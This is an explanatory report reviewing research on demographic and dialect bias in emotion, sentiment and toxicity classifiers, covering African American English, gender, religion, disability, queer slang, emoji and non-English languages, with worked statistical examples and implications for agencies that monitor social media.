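Different people labelled the two sets of tweets. A quarter of the dialect-dense tweets had one annotator and the rest had two, while the other tweets averaged 3.4 annotators each. Having fewer annotators usually makes labels noisier, and noisy labels can cause a model's correct answers to be counted as false positives.

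An invented example shows how large the effect could be. A perfect model processes 100 tweets, of which 50 are angry, and every annotator overlooks anger in one angry tweet out of five. If one person labels the tweets, 10 angry ones are labelled non-angry, along with the 50 that really are. The model correctly flags those 10 as angry, but they count as errors, so its false positive rate is 10 out of 60, or 17%. If three people vote on each label, they overlook only about 5 angry tweets, and the same model's rate is 5 out of 55, or 9%.

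The number of annotators could therefore nearly double a false positive rate even if the model were unbiased. But in the example that adds only 8 percentage points, and SpanEmo's gap is 35. The in-group annotators also agreed well about anger (a kappa of 0.71, against 0.50 within the out-group), so they probably overlooked less than the example assumes. SpanEmo's gap is very likely real, but GPT-4o mini's is less certain because its error rates are low enough for label noise to matter.

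SpanEmo's low threshold isn't the explanation either, because GPT-4o mini and Latimer name emotions without any such threshold and show the gap too.

The neighbourhood figures are much weaker evidence of misreading. A correlation of 0.27 means the share of Black residents accounts for about 7% of the variation in predicted anger. The stronger link with the share of White residents suggests that the models also reported more anger in neighbourhoods with few White or Black residents, which in Los Angeles are often Latino. Residents of some neighbourhoods may have had more to be angry about, or may have expressed their anger more openly on Twitter. To separate misreading from real differences, researchers would need in-group labels for tweets from each neighbourhood. The medians also include Llama and the DeepSeek model, whose labels were close to random, and leave out GPT-4o mini and Latimer,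 which the researchers ran on only 2,500 tweets to save money.

The tweets are more than a decade old, and slang has changed since then. The models, including GPT-4o mini from 2024, are also old, and agencies can now buy much stronger ones. No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on current models, so it is unclear whether the gap in false anger has narrowed. The closest evidence comes from related tasks.

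### The same pattern in toxicity classifiers

As early as 2016, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor warned in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* that sentiment analysis might mischaracterise dialect speakers' opinions or omit them altogether. They also published a collection of 830,000 tweets whose language matched that of African American areas, and most later studies have drawn on their work.

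The first large results concerned toxicity. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained classifiers on two popular sets of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled. One classifier wrongly labelled 46% of harmless tweets in African American English as offensive, against 9% of harmless tweets in the English typical of White users. The other wrongly labelled 26% and 4.5%, respectively, as abusive. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found bias in the same direction with all five datasets they tried.

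The way the dataset was built helps explain the 46%. Its tweets came from a Twitter search for terms in a hate speech database, and crowdworkers labelled 77% of them as offensive. A classifier trained on such data has few examples of harmless uses of the words in it.

Sap and colleagues then ran the first classifier on tweets from people who had stated their own race. It marked tweets by Black users as offensive 1.5 times as often as tweets by White users. The ratio was about two when they compared tweets by dialect, as one would expect if the classifier reacts to a dialect that only some Black users write in. These comparisons of unlabelled tweets assume that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects, an assumption the researchers acknowledge they didn't test.

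Toxicity classifiers in current use still give African American English higher scores. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used public model, and found that its average scores for African American English were 1.8 times as high for toxicity and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate". Ghimire emphasises that a biased score causes harm through the threshold someone sets, which determines which posts a platform removes.

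Toxicity is different from anger, since a furious post may not be abusive and an abusive one may be cheerful in tone. But toxicity and emotion models both learn from strangers' judgements of short texts, and both wrongly label posts as hostile when the writer's own community finds no hostility in them.

### Swear words or grammar

In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) tested whether classifiers react only to swear words. If so, developers could concentrate on teaching them when swearing is friendly. The researchers replaced the swear words in about 6,000 African American English tweets with milder ones and compared the classifications. A classifier labelled one tweet containing "ain't none wrong with yo ass you just wanna go off on me" as hate speech, but labelled it as normal when "butt" replaced "ass".

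| Label | Original tweets | After replacing swear words |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive (first classifier) | 96% | 64% |
| Abusive (second classifier) | 68% | 51% |
| Hate speech (second classifier) | 28% | 5% |

Swear words clearly affect the labels, but most of the tweets were still labelled "offensive" without them. Imperfect editing explains some of these labels. When the researchers checked 50 of the edited tweets, 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. Bose, Pandey and Fund's *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* repeated the experiment and confirmed the direction of the effect, but found that its size depended heavily on the choice of replacement words.

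Harris and colleagues also looked for an effect of grammar and found almost none. The first classifier labelled 28% of all their dialect tweets as offensive, and between 25% and 29% of those with features such as habitual "be" or "ain't". However, they compared dialect tweets only with other dialect tweets, which would not show whether the grammar raised scores across the whole collection. They recommend a direct comparison with standard grammar.

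Topic may also play a part. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) found that some topics were both more common in tweets resembling African American English and more likely to be labelled "abusive". The surest way to separate dialect from topic is to write the same message in both varieties. Harris and colleagues cite an earlier study that did this and found that software was more likely to label the African American English version as angry or fearful.

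### Prejudice that dialect triggers

Language models learn from much of the internet, including mockery of how Black people speak, so they can absorb associations that go well beyond swear words. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the matched guise method from sociolinguistics, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. Hofmann and colleagues gave 12 language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, sentences such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and their General American English equivalents. They then measured how likely each model was to describe the speaker with particular adjectives. The prompts never mentioned race.

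A common way to score the result is to compare probabilities on a logarithmic scale:

q = log P(adjective | dialect version) − log P(adjective | General American version)

If a model gives "aggressive" a probability of 0.02 after the dialect version and 0.01 after the other version, the score q is log 2, or about 0.69. A positive score for a negative adjective means the dialect alone made the description more likely.

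The adjectives that GPT-2 and two other older models associated most strongly with African American English included "lazy", "stupid" and "aggressive". Across the models, the associations were more negative than any stereotypes about African Americans that psychologists had recorded among Americans since 1933. When Hofmann and colleagues asked explicitly about African Americans, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave only positive descriptions. The researchers also invented trials in which the only evidence was a statement by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of the others. Among convicted murderers, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of those who used African American English and 22.8% of the others. No court works this way, but the experiment shows that dialect can shift a judgement unrelated to language.

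Larger models processed the dialect better but showed more prejudice against its speakers. Training with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, improved the models' overt statements about Black people but had no clear effect on the hidden associations. An agency therefore can't assume that a more capable model, or one with more polite output, is free of this prejudice.

Unlike the hate speech classifiers, these models responded to grammar. Every feature that Hofmann and colleagues tested, including habitual "be" and copula absence, strengthened the stereotypes. Misspellings and other dialects, such as Appalachian English, did not produce the same effect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six newer open models on a different task. The models tended to continue a text in standard English even when it had begun in the dialect, and the strongest trigger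 was negative concord, as in "ain't nobody". A prompted model may therefore react to posts that contain no swear words.

Studies from 2026 find that the associations persist. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten open models on judgements about tenants, neighbours and roommates, and all ten linked African American English with more negative adjectives. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used a task closer to emotion detection, in which GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 rated tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The models rated the African American English versions as more aggressive and less polite. The gap generally widened when a model was given both versions side by side, though not for every Llama model. An analyst makes a similar comparison when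 asking a model which of several posts look most threatening.

These matched pairs address two of the doubts about the Los Angeles study. The content is the same in both varieties, and the comparison doesn't need annotators to decide what the writer felt. Both studies also include GPT-4o mini, which makes the model's gap in false anger more credible.

When a crowdworker creates a matched pair by turning "I saw his ass yesterday" into "I saw him yesterday", the change may remove some real emphasis, and a model that responds to that emphasis isn't necessarily prejudiced. Hofmann, Abdullah and Kondapally's teams also all took their pairs from the same set of 2,019 rewritten tweets. The originals came from Blodgett and colleagues' collection and were chosen because a program had rated them as almost certainly African American English. The newer studies therefore show that the bias persists across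 models, but they add little evidence about other writers or milder uses of the dialect.

### Distress that models miss

When police use emotion models, the most dangerous error is detecting anger that isn't there, but for a health or relief agency it is missing people who need help. In the Los Angeles study, SpanEmo missed sadness about three times as often in dialect-dense tweets, and the other models missed it between 1.3 and 1.5 times as often.

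Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, found a similar failure with depression. They recruited 868 US adults, half Black and half White, matched by age and gender. Participants shared their Facebook posts and reported their own symptoms on a standard nine-question depression questionnaire. White participants with more severe depression used "I", "me" and "my" more often, a pattern found in many earlier studies. Among Black participants, use of these words was unrelated to depression. The same was true of posts about feeling worthless or like an outsider.

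The researchers then trained models to predict depression scores and tested them on each group:

| Training posts | Correlation for White participants | Correlation for Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants' posts | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants' posts | 0.20 | 0.13 |

A correlation of 0.39 means the predictions account for about 15% of the variation in depression scores, which is modest. A correlation of 0.13 means they account for less than 2%, which makes them nearly useless. With 434 people in each group, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Training on Black participants' own posts didn't help, although the usual advice is to train on more representative data.

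Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in ways they didn't measure. In published replies, De Freitas and Wang both consider the first idea premature. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, points out that Facebook posts are very public, and that people who face racism may have more reason to keep mental illness to private conversations. Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, objects that the researchers used weak methods, and that stronger models might find signals theirs missed. Wang also finds it odd that the model trained on Black participants' posts did better on White participants than on Black ones, since models normally do best on the kind of data they learned from.

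If De Freitas is right that people withhold their distress from public posts, better software will not find it there. Health officials who track a population's mood would then mistake suffering communities for calm ones. De Choudhury, an outside expert, said in Science News' *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people’s Facebook posts* that a failure of this kind would have "profound public health implications".

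The study grouped people by race and didn't measure dialect, so it can't show whether African American English caused the failure. It does show that a model can overestimate anger and underestimate distress in the same community.

### Remedies and how well they work

Dorn and colleagues recommend having people from the writers' own community label the data. In their study, testing models against such labels revealed errors that didn't show in the average scores. They didn't train a model on these labels, so the benefit of doing so for emotion detection hasn't been measured. The depression results suggest that training data from the right group may not be enough, although that study changed whose posts the model learned from, not who labelled them.

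Instructions can change the labels that outsiders give. Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers, three-quarters of whom were White, whether tweets could offend anyone. They scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. The average for tweets in African American English was 0.55, but it fell to 0.44 when the instructions either mentioned the tweet's dialect or asked workers to consider the author's likely race. The experiment doesn't show that the lower ratings were more accurate, and some workers may only have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

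Annotators' ratings also vary with their attitudes. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of research on automated moderation, describes a 2022 experiment on this by Sap and other researchers. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Instructions may have little effect on such annotators, so a project may also need to choose its annotators carefully.

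The methods that helped people don't seem to help models. When Kondapally and colleagues told the models which tweets were in African American English, the gap in ratings grew. Dorn and colleagues gave their prompted models examples of tweets that outsiders had misunderstood, with explanations by speakers of the dialect, but these made almost no difference to accuracy.

Developers can also change the training. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used adversarial training, which penalises a classifier if its internal representation of a text reveals the dialect. This substantially reduced the classifier's false positive rate on African American English, with little loss of accuracy. An anger classifier trained this way could miss real anger, because some of the dialect features it learns to ignore may express emotion. Harris and colleagues cite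 research in which correcting the training labels worked better than common debiasing techniques.

Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned models to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced Llama 3.1's bias on several traits, including calmness and politeness, when it rated one tweet at a time. The gains weren't consistent when it compared two tweets, and the improvements they highlight don't include aggression, the trait closest to anger. Asking the models to avoid bias also helped in most cases, but the results varied from run to run. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* instead adjusts a model's internal activity as it runs. This made the models more likely to stay in the dialect, with about twice the improvement of the next best method, but the experiment didn't test emotion labels.

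Latimer is the only remedy that Dorn and colleagues tested directly on the dialect gap in emotion labels:

| Measure | GPT-4o mini | Latimer |
|---|---|---|
| False anger, dialect-dense ÷ other tweets | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| False disgust, dialect-dense ÷ other tweets | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Missed joy, dialect-dense ÷ other tweets | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Mean F1 over all emotions | 0.59 | 0.56 |

All three gaps are only slightly smaller for Latimer, and with so few labelled tweets, some of the improvement may be due to chance. Its mean F1 is a little lower. Latimer still wrongly detected anger more than twice as often in dialect-dense tweets.

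An agency could correct its counts without changing the model by applying separate error rates for each dialect. It would then have to estimate the dialect of every post. Storing that estimate in a file on a named person would come close to recording that person's race. The correction is easier to defend for totals, if the agency discards the dialect scores afterwards.

Testing a model for the problem takes much less work than fixing it. With 100 non-angry posts in each variety, labelled by people who know how the writers talk, a gap like SpanEmo's (25% against 60%) would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. A handful of annotators could do this in a few days, and it would give an agency current figures for its own model and city, which no published study can provide.

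## Errors for other groups and languages

Researchers can test a model for errors affecting Muslim women in three ways. They can measure how accurately the model labels emotion in posts by Muslim women, such as "The power is out again." They can check whether the word "Muslim" changes the score of a post about a Muslim woman, such as a neighbour's "The Muslim woman next door has no power." They can also tell the model to imagine being a Muslim woman and see how its answers change.

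Only the test on the woman's own post measures the errors that members of a group face when they write. If the word "Muslim" lowers a score, posts about Muslims will look unhappier or more hostile than they are, whoever wrote them. A model's answers when prompted to imagine a person show which stereotypes it has learned. Most of the evidence on groups other than speakers of African American English comes from the last two kinds of test, because they don't require finding writers and asking what they felt.

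### Changing one word

In a template test, researchers write a sentence with a gap, fill the gap with different names or identity words, and compare the scores. Everything else in the sentence stays the same, so any difference comes from the word in the gap. The average change over *n* pairs of sentences is:

mean change = [(a₁ − b₁) + (a₂ − b₂) + … + (aₙ − bₙ)] / n

Here a₁ and b₁ are the scores of the two versions of the first sentence. Suppose a model gives "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking" a sadness score of 0.71, and 0.68 when "dad" replaces "mom", a change of 0.03. If two more pairs give changes of −0.05 and 0.02, the mean change is zero, even though the score changed with gender in every pair.

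In the best-known test of this kind, *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) wrote 8,640 short sentences from 11 templates and added them to the material for an open competition. The 50 competing teams ran their 219 systems on these sentences without knowing their purpose. To test for racial bias, the researchers compared sentences containing common African American first names, such as Latisha and Darnell, with the same sentences containing names such as Katie and Adam.

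| Score | Systems scoring African American names higher | Systems scoring European American names higher | No consistent difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Sadness | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| Joy | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Positive sentiment | 4 | 29 | 3 |

Most systems therefore leaned slightly towards the stereotype. Where a system consistently favoured one set of names, scores typically differed by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. If posts' scores were spread evenly over that scale, a shift of this size would move about one post in a hundred across any given threshold.

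The results for gender were less uniform. More systems gave higher joy and anger scores to sentences about women, and more gave higher fear scores to sentences about men. The average changes were again no more than 0.03 in systems with a consistent difference, although the largest change for a single pair was 0.34. The systems with no consistent gender difference weren't necessarily fairer, because their scores typically moved by about 0.04 in either direction when the gender changed. Most of them also did badly on real tweets. A model reported to have "no significant bias" may therefore still have scores that change erratically with gender.

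Kiritchenko and Mohammad also tested a simple model trained only on the competition's tweets. It gave very slightly higher anger scores to European American names, the reverse of the stereotyped pattern in the other systems. That pattern may therefore have come from resources the teams added, such as word lists and text from elsewhere, though the researchers didn't trace the cause.

### Religion, nationality and disability

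Hand-written templates are short and stilted, and their writers have to think of every identity and situation in advance. In *BTC-SAM*, Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues (2025) had language models write longer sentences and then rewrite each one for other identities. They ran all the versions through 14 popular sentiment models and counted a sentence as a failure if any two versions' scores differed by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

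| Type of identity | Identities compared | Failures, averaged over the models |
|---|---|---|
| Disability | 4 | 20.5% |
| Sexual orientation | 4 | 17.2% |
| Religion | 4 | 17.0% |
| Nationality | 5 | 14.4% |
| Race | 5 | 11.2% |
| Age | 3 | 11.0% |
| Gender | 2 | 5.8% |

These changes are much larger than the typical ones in 2018, but the table is a poor guide to which groups fare worst, because sentences with more versions have more pairs that can differ. A sentence with "he" and "she" versions has one pair, while a sentence with Christian, Jewish, Muslim and Sikh versions has six. If each of those six pairs had an independent 3% chance of differing, about 17% of the sentences would fail, so religion could look worse than gender even if the models treated any two religions more alike than men and women.

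CrowS-Pairs, an older set of sentences, avoids this problem because each sentence has only two versions. The same models had failure rates on it of 13% for gender and race, 12% for religion and 11% for nationality. The rates were still higher for sexual orientation (20%) and disability (31%). However, the CrowS-Pairs sentences express stereotypes written down by crowdworkers, and a stereotype about one group may make no sense when the sentence names another.

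For the disability figure, Kardkovács and colleagues compared blind people, deaf people, autistic people and wheelchair users with one another, but not with non-disabled people. The result therefore shows that the models react to the kind of disability a sentence mentions, but not whether they rate disabled people lower than others. Failure rates in general also don't show which group got the lower score.

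Sometimes the rewriting changed more than the identity. In one case, a Christian athlete was training for a basketball tournament, a Jewish athlete for the Maccabiah Games and a Muslim athlete for a kabaddi tournament, so any difference in a model's scores might have come from the sporting event. The researchers discarded 2,248 faulty cases. Among the valid ones, small changes in wording had a considerable effect on the scores. Some models gave similar scores to "he" and "she" in a sentence about being extremely competitive, but different scores when the sentence said the person "wasn't competitive at all", which shows that a model can pass a template test with one phrasing and fail with another.

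### Identity words in sentiment tools

The cause of such errors is usually easy to see in tools that use word lists. SentiStrength, which social scientists often use, lists "gay" and "queer" as negative words, so it lowers the score of a post about a gay wedding if the post contains the word "gay". The word lists VADER and AFINN wrongly score "same gender loving", a term some Black people use for themselves, as positive because they list "loving" as a positive word.

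LIWC, another common tool, measures emotional words as a share of all the words in a text. "This woman feels wonderful" has one positive word in four, while "This bisexual transgender woman feels wonderful" has one in six and gets a less positive score. LIWC doesn't list either identity as negative, but the extra words lower the score, which penalises anyone who has to state an identity that other people can leave unsaid.

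An analyst can edit a word list but not a commercial neural network. Google's sentiment service has given sentences the same score whether they described a man as straight, gay or bisexual, but a rarer description such as "fluid" changed the score. Google most likely made the service ignore a list of common identity words. This stops the word "gay" from lowering a score but doesn't protect smaller groups. It may also remove useful context. For example, "sickening" is high praise in drag culture, and a model that ignores every sign of a queer setting is more likely to classify it as disgust.

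### Gender in newer models

In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six language models, including GPT-5 mini. They wrote a male and a female version of each of 1,000 descriptions of people in photographs and asked the models to choose from 26 emotions. They then checked whether each model chose each emotion more often for one gender.

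The study concludes that most of the models are biased for at least one emotion, but its figures provide little evidence of this. Of 155 comparisons, four were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, none of them for GPT-5 mini, when chance alone would produce about eight. However, the test compares totals, so it would miss changes in a model's answers for many individual descriptions if those changes cancelled out.

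The researchers also tried to correct Mistral 7B, a small open model, in several ways:

| Method | Emotions with a significant gender difference (of 26) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 1 |
| Telling the model to disregard any gender bias | 1 |
| Adding two worked examples with different genders and the same emotions | 5 |
| Adding a worked example with step-by-step reasoning | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on 100 descriptions, each in both genders | 0 |

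Herbert and colleagues infer that a developer must retrain a model to reduce its bias. The evidence is thin, because one significant result in 26 is what chance would produce, and a fall from one to none could also be chance. The clearest finding is that worked examples seem to have made the bias worse, even though they showed the model that gender shouldn't matter.

Another of their experiments suggests that training data can matter more than the gender in the text. They trained one copy of the model only on descriptions of women and another only on descriptions of men, then tested both on descriptions that didn't mention gender. The copy trained on women predicted suffering 79 times and disquiet 76 times, while the copy trained on men predicted suffering 20 times and disquiet 188 times. Each copy was trained on only 200 descriptions, so the difference may come from which scenes the researchers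 happened to pick.

### Models that imagine being someone else

Okawa and colleagues repeated their test of Llama 3.1 405B on short scenes, described earlier, with an identity added to the prompt. After each scene, the model had to complete a sentence such as "As a woman, I think the emotion involved in this situation is". The scenes stayed the same, so any change in the answers came from how the model portrayed such a person's judgement.

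The model was less accurate when answering as a person who was female, Black, poor or less educated, and least accurate as a low-income Black woman. As a Black person, it more often mistook sadness for anger, which lowered its accuracy in those comparisons to about 76%, against 81% for White personas. As a low-income woman, it over-reported fear, and its accuracy there was 46% to 48%, against 53% to 57% for the other personas. As a low-income Black woman, it made both errors. As an Asian person, it often labelled negative emotions as shame, and as a Hindu person, as guilt. As a physically disabled person, it answered "frustration" for more than a quarter of all emotions.

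The experiment shows that the model associates groups with particular feelings, and that these associations combine when a persona belongs to several groups. It does not measure errors on posts by Black women or disabled people, because GPT-4o wrote the scenes and the imagined person is their reader, not their author. The accuracy figures also treat GPT-4o's intended emotion as the correct answer.

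Some of these associations may reflect real differences. The researchers gave 135 of the scenes to 60 people, and the Black participants, like the Black personas, were more likely to mistake fear for anger. The women were more likely to mistake anger for fear. The differences were larger among the participants than in the model, but only 16 of the participants were Black, and everyone had to choose from six emotions.

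An analyst who adds a writer's presumed race or religion to the prompt to get a more sensitive reading may instead get the model's stereotype of that group. Telling models that a tweet was in African American English similarly made their ratings worse.

### Men's posts

*Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test on real writers. It analysed 1.7 million English posts from TalkLife, a platform where people share their feelings and tag each post with their mood. Because the writers tag their own posts, the test doesn't depend on annotators' guesses. The researchers counted an error when a model labelled a negative mood as positive or the reverse, and separately when it labelled an emotional post as neutral.

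Models made more errors on men's posts than on women's. In a preregistered design, they confused positive and negative significantly more often for men in all 18 comparisons of overall sentiment and in 43 of 45 comparisons of broader emotions such as sadness and fear. The error rate was never significantly higher for women. Language models added later showed the same pattern, although the researchers tested only models they could run themselves, to protect users' privacy.

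People also seem to find men's emotions harder to identify from text. In a separate set of 1,001 descriptions of emotional events, annotators who didn't know the writer's gender chose the wrong emotion for 27.8% of men's descriptions and 23.6% of women's. Men may put fewer clues to their feelings into words, or annotators may miss the clues they give. Either way, a model trained on such annotators' labels starts with the same weakness.

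This result is compatible with the template tests, in which many systems gave higher emotion scores to sentences about women. Those sentences differed only in the words for the person, such as "she" or "my aunt", so those words caused the difference in scores. TalkLife users chose their own wording, so real differences in expression could affect the results.

The gap matters when an analyst compares groups. Suppose the same share of women and men are sad, and a model misses a share *e* of the sad posts by women and *e* + Δ of those by men. Sadness will then appear to be higher among women by:

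apparent increase = (1 − e) / (1 − e − Δ) − 1

If the model misses 40% of women's sad posts and 46% of men's, the apparent increase is 0.60 / 0.54 − 1, or 11%. Smirnov and colleagues found apparent increases above 10% for 48% of their combinations of model and mood, and as high as 50%. For comparison, they cite earlier work in which sadness on US social media rose by 40% after the basketball player Kobe Bryant died.

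These figures compare an all-female group with an all-male one, but real groups are mixed. If women write 60% of the posts in one week and 40% in the next, sadness as measured by the same model will fall by only about 2%. That is small compared with the response to a major disaster, but it could explain a slight drift in a trend line.

The gap was smallest for posts tagged "annoyed", "frustrated" and "angry", and among the largest for "lonely". A health agency looking for isolated men would therefore miss many of them, though a police force looking for angry men might hardly notice the gap.

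### Queer slang and reclaimed slurs

Many queer people use slurs about themselves with affection or pride, and some communities use mock rudeness to build solidarity. Toxicity classifiers handle both uses of language badly. One often-cited comparison found that the algorithm used to moderate comments on the New York Times website gave higher toxicity scores to tweets by contestants on a drag queen television show than to tweets by white nationalists.

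Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues examined the problem in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), a year before the Los Angeles study, which had the same lead author. They collected tweets in which non-binary users used slurs without apparent hostility, turned them into 109 templates, and filled these with different slurs. Six transgender and non-binary annotators then judged whether each text would be harmful if a member of the targeted group had written it, and whether it would be if an outsider had.

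The researchers tested five models, and the language models did worst on texts that showed signs of coming from someone in the targeted group, with F1 scores of 0.24 or less. When harmful posts are rare, false alarms alone can produce a score this low. If 5 posts in 100 are harmful and a model flags 40, including all 5, its recall is perfect, but its precision is 12.5% and its F1 score is 0.22. The researchers chose tweets that a toxicity model had rated as highly toxic, so the error rate on ordinary posts by queer people is probably lower.

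*SLAyiNG* (2025) gives figures for a broader range of queer slang. Every example in its collection is harmless, so the share that a classifier flags is its false positive rate. A classifier that developers use to filter training data flagged 7.8% of the examples, and a model built to detect subtle hate speech flagged 31.2%. Reclaimed slurs got the highest scores, but some other slang scored just as high, probably because the classifiers scored the words by their mainstream meaning. For example, a misogynistic insult can be used in queer slang to praise someone's style.

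Both studies concern toxicity, and no study yet seems to have directly measured false anger or missed joy in queer people's posts. Emotion models could easily mislabel banter in these posts as anger, as they do with banter in African American English, because both use the same kind of friendly insult.

Dorn and colleagues told the models who the author was and asked them to reason step by step, but this helped only a little. The annotators' task suggests a deeper difficulty, since the same words can be harmless or harmful depending on who writes them. A monitoring agency usually doesn't know enough about the author to tell. To find out, it would have to record people's sexuality or gender identity, which could put them in more danger than a wrong label would.

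### Skin-tone emoji

Users can choose one of five skin tones for many emoji of hands and people, and these versions make up about half of the official emoji list. *Digital Skin, Digital Bias* (Li, Meka and colleagues, 2026) examined how four families of small language models represent the skin-toned versions. A model turns each emoji into a list of numbers, and the researchers measured whether the numbers for each skin tone were closer to those for a set of "good" emoji or a set of "bad" ones.

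For emoji of people in various roles, the Llama and Qwen models placed light-skinned versions closer to the good set than dark-skinned ones, while the Mistral model did the opposite. The Mistral model also used five tokens for the dark skin tone but two for each of the others, which makes posts with dark-skinned emoji slightly slower and more expensive to process.

Li and colleagues didn't score any posts, so their work can't show that a thumbs-up with a darker skin tone changes the emotion a model assigns. It might do so simply because software that converts emoji into text can turn the emoji into "thumbs up: dark skin tone", and a word list may treat "dark" as gloomy. An agency could check its own system in minutes by scoring the same post with each of the five skin tones.

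### Other languages

The gaps between languages are larger than most gaps between groups. In the 2025 emotion competition described earlier, the best score for Hindi was more than twice the best score for Swahili. Part of that difference may come from the tests, because the kinds of text and the annotators varied by language. Even so, an agency that monitors posts in Swahili can't assume that a model will perform as well as it does in English or Hindi.

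Systems do better when they have labelled examples in the right language. *SemEval-2023 Task 12* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier competition to rate tweets in 14 African languages as positive, neutral or negative. Where the teams had training tweets in the language, the best team averaged an F1 score of 0.71. For Oromo and Tigrinya, which had no training tweets, the best average was 0.58. Because the languages differ, the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much missing training data lowers scores. Relief workers could still face this problem, since an emergency may strike a region whose language has few labelled posts.

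A single accuracy score for Arabic can hide differences between its dialects. News and official documents use Modern Standard Arabic, while people on social media often write in their local dialect, with no fixed spelling and sometimes in Latin letters. The same phrase can express opposite feelings in different dialects. In Lebanon or Syria, people thank someone for their work with words that mean "may God give you health". In Morocco, the word for health in that phrase means "fire", and the thanks can sound like a curse. A model trained on posts from one country could therefore label polite thanks from another as hostile.

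Many bilingual people also switch languages within a post. *SemEval-2020 Task 9* (Patwa, Aguilar and colleagues, 2020) reports a competition to classify the sentiment of such tweets. The best F1 scores were 0.75 for mixed Hindi and English and 0.81 for mixed Spanish and English. These scores are respectable, but the competition had no matching set of tweets in one language, so they can't be used to measure how much switching reduces accuracy. The teams also knew which pair of languages to expect, whereas a monitoring system has to identify the languages and may discard a mixed post before any model scores it.

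An agency can avoid the shortage of models by translating every post into English first. *Sentiment after Translation* (Salameh, Mohammad and Kiritchenko, 2015) tested this on Arabic social media posts. An English sentiment system did about as well on the translations as an Arabic system did on the originals, but translation significantly reduced human readers' ability to recover the original sentiment. Translation software has improved greatly since then, so the loss is probably smaller now. The result still casts doubt on the common safeguard of having an analyst who doesn't know the language check a flagged post by reading its translation.

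### Groups that researchers have hardly tested

Non-binary people are missing from most of this work. TalkLife lets users give their gender as non-binary, but Smirnov and colleagues had too few posts by such users to analyse. The image descriptions that Herbert's team used cover only men and women, as do the 2018 templates.

The evidence above on disabled people and religious minorities comes from sentences that mention them and personas that imitate them. *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis and Toxicity Detection Models* (2021) also examines sentences that people use when discussing disability. A blind person's posts about a power cut may never mention blindness, so testing a model on the word "blind" does not measure how it classifies those posts.

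Another gap concerns immigrants who post in a second language, which matters because border agencies and police take an interest in what they write. A learner's English may be blunter than the writer intends. For example, someone who hasn't mastered phrases like "could you possibly" may write "You must help us" as a plea, and a model might classify it as a demand.

Filling these gaps would require posts from people who state both which group they belong to and what they felt. TalkLife's users supplied their gender and mood while using the platform. A similar collection for undocumented immigrants or religious minorities would let researchers test for errors in these groups, but it would also be a list of vulnerable people and their feelings, which a hostile government could demand or steal.

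## Mapping public mood in disasters and epidemics

Relief and health agencies usually want to know whether a town is more frightened than it was last week, or than a neighbouring town, rather than what one person felt. They or their contractors combine thousands of posts scored for emotion into an index. They have to work out where each post came from and decide how to average the scores, what to compare the average with, and how big a change should trigger an alert.

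### Locating and averaging posts

Only 1% to 2% of tweets carry geographic coordinates, according to research cited in *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm*, so analysts who want more posts have to guess the location. In *Beyond What Is Visible*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the January 2025 fires around Los Angeles and Hurricane Helene, which hit Florida in 2024. They used coordinates when available, otherwise used a language model to infer a place from the text, and fell back on the location in the user's profile. A profile usually names the user's home town, so someone who has fled to another city may still be counted as posting from home.

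The best-known way of averaging is the Hedonometer, a happiness index that Dodds, Harris and colleagues (2011), in *Temporal patterns of happiness and information in a global social network*, built at the University of Vermont. They paid online workers to rate 10,222 common words from 1 (sad) to 9 (happy), with 50 ratings for each word. "Laughter" averaged 8.50, "food" 7.44 and "greed" 3.06. A program pools all the words from a day's tweets and calculates:

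happiness = (h₁f₁ + h₂f₂ + … + hₙfₙ) / (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

Here h is a word's rating and f is the number of times it appears. If "food" appeared three times, "greed" appeared once and no other words were rated, the score would be (3 × 7.44 + 3.06) / 4, or 6.35. The program normally leaves out words rated between 4 and 6, because words like "the" are so common that they would hide any change.

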